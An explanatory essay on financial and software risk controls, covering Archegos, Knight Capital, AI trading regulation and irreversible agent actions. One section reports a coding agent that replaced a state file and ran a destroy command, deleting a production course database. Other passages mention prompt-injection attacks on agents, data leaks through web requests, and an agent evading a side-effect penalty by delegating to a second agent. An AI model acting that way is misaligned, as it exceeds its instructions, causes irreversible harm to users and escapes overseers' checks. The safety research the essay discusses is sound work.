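After the market closed on Monday, March 22, ViacomCBS announced that it would sell $3 billion of new shares. A company has more reason to issue shares when their price is high, so Archegos's own buying may have encouraged the sale. The share price fell by about 10% the next day.

Archegos responded by adding about $2.6 billion of positions, mostly in its largest holdings. The SEC alleges that Archegos wanted to support prices and avoid further margin calls, which are demands from the banks for more money. But the purchases used up cash it needed for the calls it already faced. By Wednesday morning it had almost no cash left, and $2.5 billion was due that day.

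Prices kept falling on Wednesday. ViacomCBS priced its new shares at only $85, and a US rule affecting Chinese companies hurt several of the fund's other large holdings. Archegos's chief risk officer, Scott Becker, persuaded one bank to return $248 million of spare margin by claiming that the fund still had $9 billion in cash. That money let the fund meet the previous day's margin calls, but by evening it expected new calls totaling $10.7 billion.

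Archegos's own money fell from $36.2 billion on Monday to $32.7 billion on Tuesday, $16.9 billion on Wednesday and $9.2 billion on Thursday. This $27 billion loss was only about 17% of its $160 billion gross exposure.

On Thursday evening, Archegos held a call with its largest banks to try to keep them from selling everything at once. Each bank had a reason to sell early, because the others' sales would lower the value of what it still held. The talks failed, and the banks declared the fund in default and closed its positions. Investors later sued Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, alleging that the banks had used their knowledge of the fund's troubles to sell first. A federal appeals court ruled 3–0 for the banks, Stempel reported for Reuters.

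### What a check at fixed prices misses

Suppose a fund holds $150 of shares and owes $120. Its holdings are 5 times its own money of $30, so it meets a leverage limit of 5. But suppose its own buying has raised the share price by 25%. Without that increase, the shares would be worth $120 and the fund would have nothing left after repaying its debt. The fund could still have met the limit after every purchase, because its leverage was calculated at the latest price, with the gains counted as its own money.

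A better check would value the shares at what the fund would get by selling them all. If that is 10% less than their quoted value, the shares are worth $135, the fund's own money is $15 and its leverage is 9.

The time a sale would take also matters. Archegos told one bank that it could sell its whole portfolio in 30 days, with its sales making up 10% to 15% of daily trading. According to the SEC, Archegos's internal analysis showed that this would take more than twice as long even at 15%, and that selling its largest positions would take months. Margin calls were due the next day, so the fund could still have been within its limits when it was already too late to get out by selling.

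No single bank could do this calculation properly because each saw only its own part of the portfolio. Archegos traded with about a dozen banks. Selling a share at 15% of its normal daily volume would look cautious to each bank, but if twelve banks planned to do so at the same time, they would together need to sell 180% of that volume and could not all carry out their plans.

By the second half of 2020, Archegos was reaching the maximum position that some banks would allow in a single company, and they were asking for more margin on new purchases. Archegos responded by opening accounts with more banks and seeking higher limits from existing ones. When one bank could not take more exposure to GSX Techedu, a Chinese company, Hwang asked another investment adviser to move its own GSX position elsewhere to make room.

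The banks also asked about the rest of the portfolio, and the SEC alleges that Archegos lied to them. Becker repeatedly told banks that the largest position was about 35% of the fund's own money, when it was often more than 60%. He and the head trader, William Tomita, told another bank that the figure was 30% when it was 98%.

In February 2021, an employee at one bank noticed that GSX's main disclosed shareholders were banks, as one would expect if they were buying shares to cover swaps. The employee worried that Archegos might have exposure to almost 20% of the company. The real figure was about 59%, but Tomita implied that the banks' holdings came from other clients' swaps, and the employee's bank increased Archegos's limit.

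More information might not have been enough. Credit Suisse (2021) commissioned an investigation that included more than 80 interviews. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse claws back pay as it faults staff for Archegos* reports that the investigators found the bank's systems had identified the risks, but the unit responsible for the account systematically ignored them. The bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos in the days before the collapse. Euromoney's *Unpacking the report on Credit Suisse's Archegos disaster* adds that the bank had deliberately reduced the margin it required from the fund, and that two people jointly in charge of the business each thought the other was running it.

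People made the important decisions. Hwang decided what to buy, his staff dealt with the banks, and bank employees approved the credit. The case is therefore evidence of how borrowing and price impact reinforce each other, not of a failure of automation. The same arithmetic would apply to a trading program or a language-model agent that borrowed against prices it could move.

### Losses and convictions

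Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, and the banks together lost more than $10 billion, as Basil reported in *Archegos' Bill Hwang requests pardon for massive fraud* (2026). Investors who had bought the same shares at inflated prices also lost money.

The US Justice Department's *Four Charged in Connection with Multibillion-Dollar Collapse of Archegos Capital Management* outlines criminal charges over two connected schemes, one to manipulate share prices and the other to defraud the banks. Hwang's lawyer argued that the trading was legal. In July 2024, a Manhattan jury convicted Hwang of charges including wire fraud, securities fraud and market manipulation. A judge sentenced him to 18 years in prison that November, as Neumeister reported in *Archegos founder Bill Hwang sentenced to 18 years for fraud* (2024). The fund's chief financial officer, Patrick Halligan, received an eight-year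 sentence in January 2025.

Hwang appealed, and in 2025 he applied for a presidential pardon. He was free on bail during the appeal when news of the application emerged in January 2026, according to Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction*. Law360's timeline, which ends in December 2025, lists no ruling on the appeal. In its last entry, Hwang asks the court to cancel its order that he compensate his victims, because the judge's clerk had accepted a job at a law firm that represents Morgan Stanley.

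## Knight Capital, 2012: an order system that lost count of its own trades

Unlike Archegos, which built its positions deliberately over many months, the stockbroker Knight Capital accidentally built positions worth $6.65 billion in about 45 minutes on the morning of August 1, 2012. Its software kept trading on customer orders that had already been filled, and the unwanted positions cost the firm more than $460 million.

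The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) settled the regulator's case against Knight and describes that morning in detail. Knight agreed to the settlement without admitting or denying the findings.

### How old code came back into use

Knight accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012. A program called SMARS sent many of Knight's orders to the exchanges. It split a "parent" order, such as a request to buy 1,000 shares, into smaller "child" orders to suit the number of shares on offer.

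On August 1, the New York Stock Exchange was due to launch a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Knight's programmers set the new code to switch on with the same flag, or yes-or-no marker, that had once switched on Power Peg.

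Power Peg originally had a counter that added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counter to an earlier point in SMARS. Knight didn't test Power Peg after the move, so it didn't discover that Power Peg could no longer stop by itself.

Knight began installing the new code on July 27, a few servers at a time. SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check the work. On seven servers the flag now switched on the new code, and on the eighth it still switched on Power Peg.

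Knight had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

### Forty-five minutes of orders

Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and each child order buys 100. A working router subtracts each purchase from the total and stops after the tenth. Without its counter, Power Peg did not subtract the purchases.

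| Child orders filled | Shares bought | Shares still needed | Shares still needed, as Power Peg calculated it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 0 | 1,000 |

After 50 child orders, the customer has the 1,000 shares they wanted and Knight is left with the other 4,000. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS.

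The faulty code processed 212 customer orders. SMARS turned them into millions of child orders, which led to 4 million trades covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. That is an average of about 19,000 trades per customer order, and about 1,500 trades a second overall. By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had a short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy later.

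In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, they made up more than half of the volume, and the price moved by more than 10%.

### A repair that spread the fault

Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had received it. That code had kept the flag from switching on Power Peg on those servers, so customer orders now triggered Power Peg there too.

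Undoing a recent change is often a sensible first step when software fails, provided the earlier version is safe under current conditions. Power Peg had done no harm for years because no orders activated it, but from August 1, orders for the new programme carried the flag that did. Removing the update restored July's software while incoming orders still carried that flag.

Knight could instead have disconnected SMARS from the exchanges before looking for the cause. The SEC faulted the firm for giving its technology staff no clear guidance on when to disconnect the system.

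### What the router had no record of

A policy can respond only to the information it receives. For a single customer order, the state has to include the number of shares already traded, and Power Peg's inputs left this number out.

Control engineers call a system closed-loop if it measures the results of its actions and uses them to choose the next one, and open-loop if it does not. Moving the counter changed Knight's program from closed-loop to open-loop. Each child order would have been reasonable if the customer still needed 1,000 shares, but trades no longer reduced that number, so the program kept sending orders.

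A working counter would have prevented this fault. The loss became so large because the router also had no information about the firm as a whole. Knight's positions were growing and its capital was shrinking, but no automatic limit restricted orders based on either.

The firm did have several controls, but each failed for a different reason:

- The unwanted shares went into an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. It had a limit of $2 million, but no automatic control enforced the limit.
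- Senior staff saw large positions building up in this account when the market opened. Their monitoring program did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these had come from.
- SMARS had a cap that kept the price of an order within 9.5% of the best price in the market when the parent order arrived. The cap did not cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening. Even where it did apply, it could not catch a flood of orders at ordinary prices.

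One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded limits on profit and loss, but the firm had no automatic limits on the router.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much such a limit could have saved. Knight's positions grew by an average of $2.5 million a second, and it eventually lost about 7% of their value. The estimate assumes that both rates were constant and that a limit would have stopped all further orders immediately.

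| Automatic limit on total positions | Time to reach it | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | Less than 1 second | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 7 minutes | $69 million |
| None | 45 minutes | $460 million |

The losses in the first three rows are probably too high, because smaller positions would have moved prices less. But a very low limit would often interrupt a large broker's normal business, so the lowest limit in the table is not necessarily the best.

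### What stopping left behind

When Knight stopped the orders, its positions stopped growing, but it still had to close them by selling shares in 80 stocks and buying back shares in 74.

The main danger for Knight was that individual stocks would return to the prices they had before its orders moved them. A fall in the whole market was less dangerous. If every stock had fallen by 1%, Knight would have lost $35 million on the shares it held and gained $31.5 million on the ones it owed, for a net loss of $3.5 million.

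For example, if Knight's buying had pushed a stock steadily from $10 to $11, Knight would have paid about $10.50 a share on average. If the price had then fallen back to $10, Knight would have lost about 50 cents a share, or almost 5%, and its own selling could have pushed the price even lower. The same would have happened in reverse with the stocks it had sold short.

A fund with plenty of capital could reduce this cost by trading slowly, as in the Almgren–Chriss model. But US brokers have to keep a minimum amount of liquid capital, and the SEC found that the accident caused Knight "significant net capital problems". Trading slowly would have exposed Knight for longer to losses it could not afford.

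Knight sold most of the remaining positions to Goldman Sachs at a discount. The loss almost bankrupted the company, according to Finance Magnates' *A costly error* (2013). Within a week, investors led by the investment bank Jefferies provided $400 million in return for securities convertible into most of Knight's shares. In July 2013, Knight's parent company merged with GETCO, a trading firm that had taken part in the rescue.

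Stopping the orders was still right, and doing it earlier would have saved most of the money. But it was incomplete as a fallback policy, because the firm also needed a way to close the positions and enough capital to survive until they were closed.

### The rule that Knight broke

The SEC had adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, applies to brokers with direct access to an exchange. It requires them to have controls that block two kinds of order before it reaches the market:

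- orders that would take a customer or the firm as a whole over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders that appear to be mistakes, because their price or size is outside set limits or because they duplicate other orders.

The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

Knight's monitoring program could not meet the first requirement, because it showed positions only after the trades had happened. A limit also has to allow for orders that are still open, which Knight's position limits did not. Suppose a firm has a limit of $10 million, a position of $9 million and ten open orders to buy $1 million of shares each. Checked against the current position, every order is acceptable, since 9 + 1 = 10. If the market fills all ten, the position is $19 million. A sound check before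 each order is therefore

current position + open orders + new order ≤ limit

Here every order is a purchase. A firm that both buys and sells has to work out the largest position that any combination of its open orders could produce.

The second requirement was a check on the orders leaving SMARS. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but it did not adequately compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. A program that blocked child orders once their total exceeded the parent order would have caught the fault even if nobody knew that Power Peg existed. The SEC also noted that a second person checking the installation could have found the missed server. Finding it would have prevented this accident, but a check on SMARS's output would also guard against faults that nobody had thought of.

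Knight's compliance department had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. In its review, the department mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned.

The firm had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks ran a weekend test and then mistakenly used the test data to quote prices on Monday morning, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved but did not consider whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

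The SEC (2013) announced that Knight had agreed to pay a $12 million penalty in the first case brought under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost in the accident. The risk of such a loss was therefore a much stronger reason than the fine to prevent the failure, but Knight still did not look for the gap.

### Kill switches and trading pauses

A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and blocks new ones. Since January 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. A kill switch cannot undo completed trades, and Knight had made 4 million of them by the end of the 45 minutes.

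A person or an automatic trigger also has to activate the switch. People may be too slow, as Knight's staff were. An automatic trigger is faster but can go off when nothing is wrong. False alarms matter for a broker of Knight's size, because disconnecting the whole firm would have interrupted about a tenth of US share trading, including orders that its other systems were handling correctly. Disconnecting only SMARS would have been much less disruptive, but staff had to know that SMARS was the source of the problem.

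Stopping trading can even increase a firm's risk. Suppose a firm buys $10 million of shares and is about to sell $10 million of futures on them. The futures rise and fall in price with the shares, so once the firm has sold them, a loss on the shares would be roughly offset by a gain on the futures. The firm therefore has little exposure to the market before the first trade or after the second. If a kill switch stops its trading between the two, the firm is left with $10 million of shares and no protection against a fall in their price.

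Exchanges can also pause trading for everyone. US exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%. If it falls 20%, they close for the day. Separate rules introduced in 2013 pause trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price stays at the edge of a permitted range for 15 seconds.

A trading pause triggered by a share index would probably not have stopped Knight, because its purchases and short sales nearly balanced and would have had little effect on the index. Pauses in single stocks are better suited to such an accident, but they are still triggered by price moves, and a firm can build up a ruinous position in heavily traded shares before any price moves far enough.

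The prospect of a pause may also encourage investors to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes when its main index moved 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index reached both limits on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the scheme. Many observers thought the rule had made the rush to sell worse, though prices might have fallen anyway.

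### Regulators and AI trading in late 2026

SMARS followed fixed instructions. Regulators now have to consider trading programs that learn or plan their own actions. Faults in these programs may be harder to find in advance.

Hall (2024), in *Monsters in the deep?*, examined how AI models could threaten financial stability. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which monitors risks to the UK financial system. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE speech monsters in the deep* (2024), his two main concerns are that deep learning models are complex and unpredictable, and that a model that pursues profit without constraints might collude with others or destabilise the market.

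In October 2025, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at that time, as Les Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The Bank of England's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, sent to Parliament in April 2026, warned that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly". The FPC had asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct, to do further work on AI agents in payments and markets.

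Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, made the fullest statement on trading in June 2026. In *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. If many agents responded the same way to the same trigger, they could worsen price swings in a crisis. She therefore wanted regulators to ask whether the financial system as a whole could observe and contain the agents' actions, as well as whether each firm used its models properly.

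Breeden raised the possibility of safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. This was an idea to explore, partly through simulated markets, rather than a planned rule. She also doubted that a person could realistically check every action an agent took. Nobody could have checked each of Knight's 1,500 trades a second, but people can still set limits in advance and decide what happens when a program reaches them.

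Phoebe Seers of Reuters (2026) described the speech as a potential change of approach, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026).

Hall returned to the subject in November, warning that autonomous agents could collude, increase volatility and threaten liquidity, meaning the willingness of traders to buy and sell (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). A kill switch could add to the liquidity problem. If many firms withdrew their agents at the same time to protect themselves, anyone who still needed to sell would find fewer buyers.

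Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr expressed concern about traders who rely on a small group of AI models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs as ECB Flags* (2026).

On November 24, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) set out expectations for firms, technology providers and social media platforms that develop or deploy AI agents for financial services. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, had earlier said in Reuters' *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025) that how fast agents can act is a main source of new risk.

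Two days later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) noted that recent incidents had shown how difficult it is to control agents, both individually and in interacting groups. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee still considered AI agents to have limited use in systemically important financial functions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). It wanted stronger safeguards as firms gave agents more authority and independence.

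Business Quarter also reports an October survey by the Bank and the FCA of how financial firms use agents:

| Use of AI agents | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Supporting decisions that people control | 80% |
| Acting within defined restrictions | 46% |
| Acting with conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Acting with broad autonomy | 2% |

These figures cover financial services generally, so they do not show how many firms let agents trade. They do suggest that most firms' agents still work under restrictions, so the design of those restrictions matters now.

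The FPC's discussion raises two difficulties for a market-wide kill switch. Firms will need to know which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. Knight's staff could not quickly trace the trades in one of their own accounts, and regulators would have to trace trades across many firms. The FPC also warned that agents could put pressure on the financial system even if each one worked as intended. A switch that responds only to faulty models would not stop them.

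## A software agent that can delete what it cannot restore

Knight could trade out of its unwanted positions, though at a high price, but data that an agent deletes may be gone for good. On the evening of February 26, 2026, the programmer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. About an hour later, the agent deleted the database of a different site, a course platform that held two and a half years of students' homework and projects. Grigorev described the incident in detail in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, published in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

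Grigorev managed both sites with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it has created in a state file. Claude had recommended a separate setup for the new site, but he combined the two to save $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to build a second copy. Fortune (2026) traced the incident to this small setup mistake.

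Grigorev stopped the process and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied the old state file to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of infrastructure. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. It then switched to "terraform destroy", which it called "cleaner and simpler" than its previous method. This command deletes everything listed in the state file, which now included the course platform.

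If the agent had run the same command before replacing the file, it would probably have deleted only the duplicates. The deletion also removed the automatic backups, so neither the agent nor Grigorev could undo it. AWS staff found a copy that he could not see from his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

A permanent deletion removes options from every later step, as ruin does for a gambler, though it usually removes only some of them. The Bellman equation accounts for this loss if the agent knows what the data will be worth. The agent usually doesn't know that yet, so it has a reason to delay the deletion.

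### What waiting is worth

Economists first studied this problem in decisions about the natural environment. A government that floods a valley for a dam cannot get the valley back, but one that waits can still build the dam later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to be more cautious about irreversible development.

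Suppose deleting an old file saves $10 in storage. There is a 10% chance that someone will need the file, and losing it would then cost $200. Waiting a week costs $1 and reveals whether anyone needs it.

- Deleting now is worth 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −$10 on average.
- Never deleting is worth $0.
- Waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = $8, because the owner deletes the file only if nobody needs it.

The table shows the same choice with smaller chances that someone needs the file.

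| Chance that someone needs the file | Delete now | Never delete | Wait a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −$10 | $0 | $8.00 |
| 2% | $6 | $0 | $8.80 |
| 0.5% | $9 | $0 | $8.95 |

At 2%, deletion would pass a simple cost-benefit test because it gains $6 on average, but waiting is still better. Deleting immediately is best only if the chance is below about 0.53%, or one in 190. Above 90%, the owner should keep the file without paying to find out more.

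Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates two measures of this benefit. The quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow and Fisher's line of work, is the value of learning to someone who waits. In the 10% case it is $9, because an owner who waits and learns gets $8, while one who waits and learns nothing can only keep the file and loses $1. The option value used by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck is the value of the best choice when waiting is possible, $8, minus the value of the better choice between deleting now and never deleting, $0. It is therefore $8. Traeger shows that whenever this second value is positive, the decision-maker should wait.

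Waiting has this value only if useful information arrives. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. If the week reveals nothing, the delay costs $1. A check that misses one needed file in five reduces the value of waiting from $8 to $4.20. If it misses more than about 42% of needed files, the owner should keep the file for good.

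Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whatever the decision. On a computer, however, people sometimes discover that a program still uses a file only when the file disappears. Before deleting it, an administrator can get this information by renaming the file for a week and seeing what breaks, and can easily change the name back.

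### Teaching agents to undo their work

Reinforcement learning researchers developed several ways to discourage irreversible actions between 2017 and 2020, mostly using simulated robots and small grid worlds. Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, trained two policies together. The forward policy does the task, and the reset policy returns everything to its starting condition. The program allows an action a in state s only if

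Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

Q_reset estimates how well the reset policy would do after the action. If the reward is 1 for a successful reset and 0 for a failed one, Q_reset is the estimated probability of success. When Q_reset is below the threshold Q_min, the reset policy takes over before the forward policy can act.

In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. Another test used a simulated arm that could knock a puck out of its own reach. The arm learned somewhat more slowly than with ordinary training, but eventually earned the same reward with half as many manual resets.

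The reset policy is unreliable early in training, so the agent still gets into some states it cannot leave. A researcher can fix this in simulation by putting the puck back, but a company whose agent deletes its database may have no other copy. The method also assumes that the agent can complete the task and then return to the start, which rules out tasks whose purpose is a permanent change.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette. A ban on irreversible actions would stop the agent from breaking the eggs. They instead subtract a penalty from the reward, so the agent can still do something irreversible if the task is worth it:

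total reward = r(s, a) − β · d

The number d measures how far the agent's action has moved the world from a baseline, the state used for comparison. The designer chooses β, the weight of the penalty.

### Measuring the damage

A simple choice for d is unreachability, which is 1 if the agent can no longer reach the baseline state and 0 if it certainly can. This measure gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues proposed relative reachability instead:

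d = (1/N) · Σ max( R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Here s is the current state, s′ is the baseline, and N is the number of possible states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. In the simplest version, it is the agent's best possible chance of ever reaching x from s. The penalty is the average loss of access across all states.

Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, measures what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go:

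d = (1/M) · Σ | V_r(s′) − V_r(s) |

The sum covers M auxiliary reward functions r, which need not be related to the task. V_r(s) is the best total reward the agent could earn from state s if r were its goal.

Suppose a computer holds ten files, and an agent can delete them but not restore them. There are 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations of files. Deleting one file makes the 512 combinations that include it unreachable. For attainable utility, suppose ten auxiliary reward functions, one for each file, each equal to 1 if its file survives and 0 otherwise. The table gives the total penalty compared with a state in which all ten files exist.

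| Files deleted | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Attainable utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 1 |

The relative reachability penalty increases with each deletion, but the first file accounts for half of the maximum. An agent that had to delete one file would have little reason to spare the other nine. Attainable utility gives the files equal weight here, but only because of the reward functions in the example. Neither measure accounts for which file matters most to its owner unless someone supplies that information.

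### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can create new problems. Krakovna and colleagues tested the obvious baseline, the starting state, in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the penalty gives the agent a reason to take the dish off the belt first. They call this interference. On a shared computer, the same penalty could lead an agent to stop other people from deleting their own files.

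Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. With this baseline, the agent has no reason to stop the customer from eating the sushi, because the customer would have eaten it anyway. But suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a side effect, and the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. This failure is known as offsetting.

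The stepwise inaction baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. A penalty based on it counts each change once, which removes the reason for offsetting. But on its own, this penalty misses delayed damage. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate and compare two futures, one with the action and one without it, in which the agent does nothing further.

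With this baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both avoided interference, offsetting and insensitivity to the size of the damage in the paper's grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues do not claim a complete solution. For example, the stepwise baseline gives an agent little reason to clean up after itself. If an agent switches off nightly backups while copying a database, it receives the penalty at that step. From then on, the backups are also off in the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by switching them on again.

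In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested attainable utility preservation in larger worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. A single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to avoid many side effects with modest overhead. But the penalty measures only the agent's own abilities. Stuart Armstrong pointed out that an agent might evade it by building a second agent to do the work while keeping its own abilities unchanged.

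### Labelling the tools

Coding and office agents rarely have a complete list of possible states, so recent work mostly classifies the tools they use. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) defines five reversibility classes and applies them to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software.

| Class | Meaning | Suggested rule for an agent | Tools |
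|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No outside effect | Act | 333 |
| R1 | Can restore the earlier state exactly | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2 | Can compensate at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | Never act without approval | 115 |

A change qualifies for R1 only if someone has recorded the full earlier state, the agent or person responsible already has permission to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A deleted public message does not qualify even if a copy exists, because people may have read it.

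The labels are still drafts. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Of those ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools that the registry placed in R1, but the review placed only two tools in that class. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Measuring how much people agree on the classes would require a second, independent reviewer.

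Waghmare and Sufi also applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, some of which contained attacks meant to misdirect the agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that distinguished reading from writing would have required approval for that action in 18 of the 29. Their session guard, which also takes earlier steps into account, would have required it in all 29. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the session guard needed 1,904 approvals, only nine more than the simple rule.

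All 11 extra cases depend on how the guard treats web requests. An agent that has read private data can leak it through the address of a web page it requests, so the guard treats such a request as irreversible unless someone has approved the destination. The same request would have been harmless before the agent had read anything. The test used old recordings, so it does not show whether people would have refused the actions or what the agent would have done next.

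### Undoing one change can erase another

In another experiment, Waghmare and Sufi let an agent edit a file and then simulated a colleague editing a different paragraph. In all four versions of the test, restoring the saved copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the colleague's work. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current file, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the file unchanged.

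The same problem appeared in other software. In a database, the agent created a table and a colleague added a row. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also deleted the colleague's row. In the version-control program Git, the usual undo command removed a colleague's later commit (a saved set of changes) from the branch and left the agent's commit in place. A guard that postponed the undo when it found later changes prevented both errors.

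An action can therefore become harder to reverse as time passes and other people build on it. Its reversibility also depends on the environment in which the agent acts. In the test, closing a browser tab lost an unsaved draft in Safari, but reopening the tab recovered the same text in Chromium and Firefox. A label based on a tool's name cannot capture these differences.

### What a change of plan costs

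Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, use a similar classification to study users who change their minds while an agent is working. Suppose an agent is organising an event, and the client moves the date. The agent doesn't need to undo its venue searches, and it can delete a calendar entry. It has to send corrections to guests it has already invited. If it has paid a non-refundable deposit, it cannot fully undo the old plan.

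Under their irreversibility cost principle, if an action conflicts with the new request and the agent can only compensate for it, no planning method can avoid the cost. If compensation is impossible, the agent cannot fully satisfy the request. The proof follows from the definitions of the classes, so the principle is mainly useful as a guide to design. For example, a better planner can wait to send an email, which it couldn't recall, until the client has confirmed the date.

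Zhai and colleagues also propose a recovery rule. The agent returns to the point just before the earliest costly or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, undoes what it can from that point on, and plans again. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, the rule matched the quality of starting over, which wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps. The rule is optimal among plans that return to a single point in the history. A plan that reversed only the conflicting actions could sometimes save more work, because later steps may still be useful.

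The paper also infers a task's difficulty from the share of its tools that are reversible or have no effect. This can mislead, because agents don't use all their tools equally often. An agent with one irreversible tool in four might never call it, or call it only once at the end.

### Blocking actions or changing the tools

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that searches for a way to undo each action before an agent takes it. Each step of the undo plan gets a score between 0 and 1, and the plan's score is the lowest of these. The filter blocks the action if the plan's score is below 0.8 or if it finds no complete plan.

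They tested the filter on customer-service tasks with six models in three industries, and it raised the average task score in only eight of the 18 combinations. For four of the six models, it improved airline scores by 0.11 to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, it cut GPT-OSS-120B's score from 0.455 to 0.213. It most often blocked returns and exchanges there, which are hard to reverse but often what a customer wants.

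The airline gains may not come from the analysis of reversibility. In a test with one model, Kang and colleagues removed almost all the undo plans, so the filter blocked nearly every action that changed anything. The score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full filter. Weak agents may do better on these tasks when something stops them from acting. The scores also measure completed tasks, not how much harm the filter prevented.

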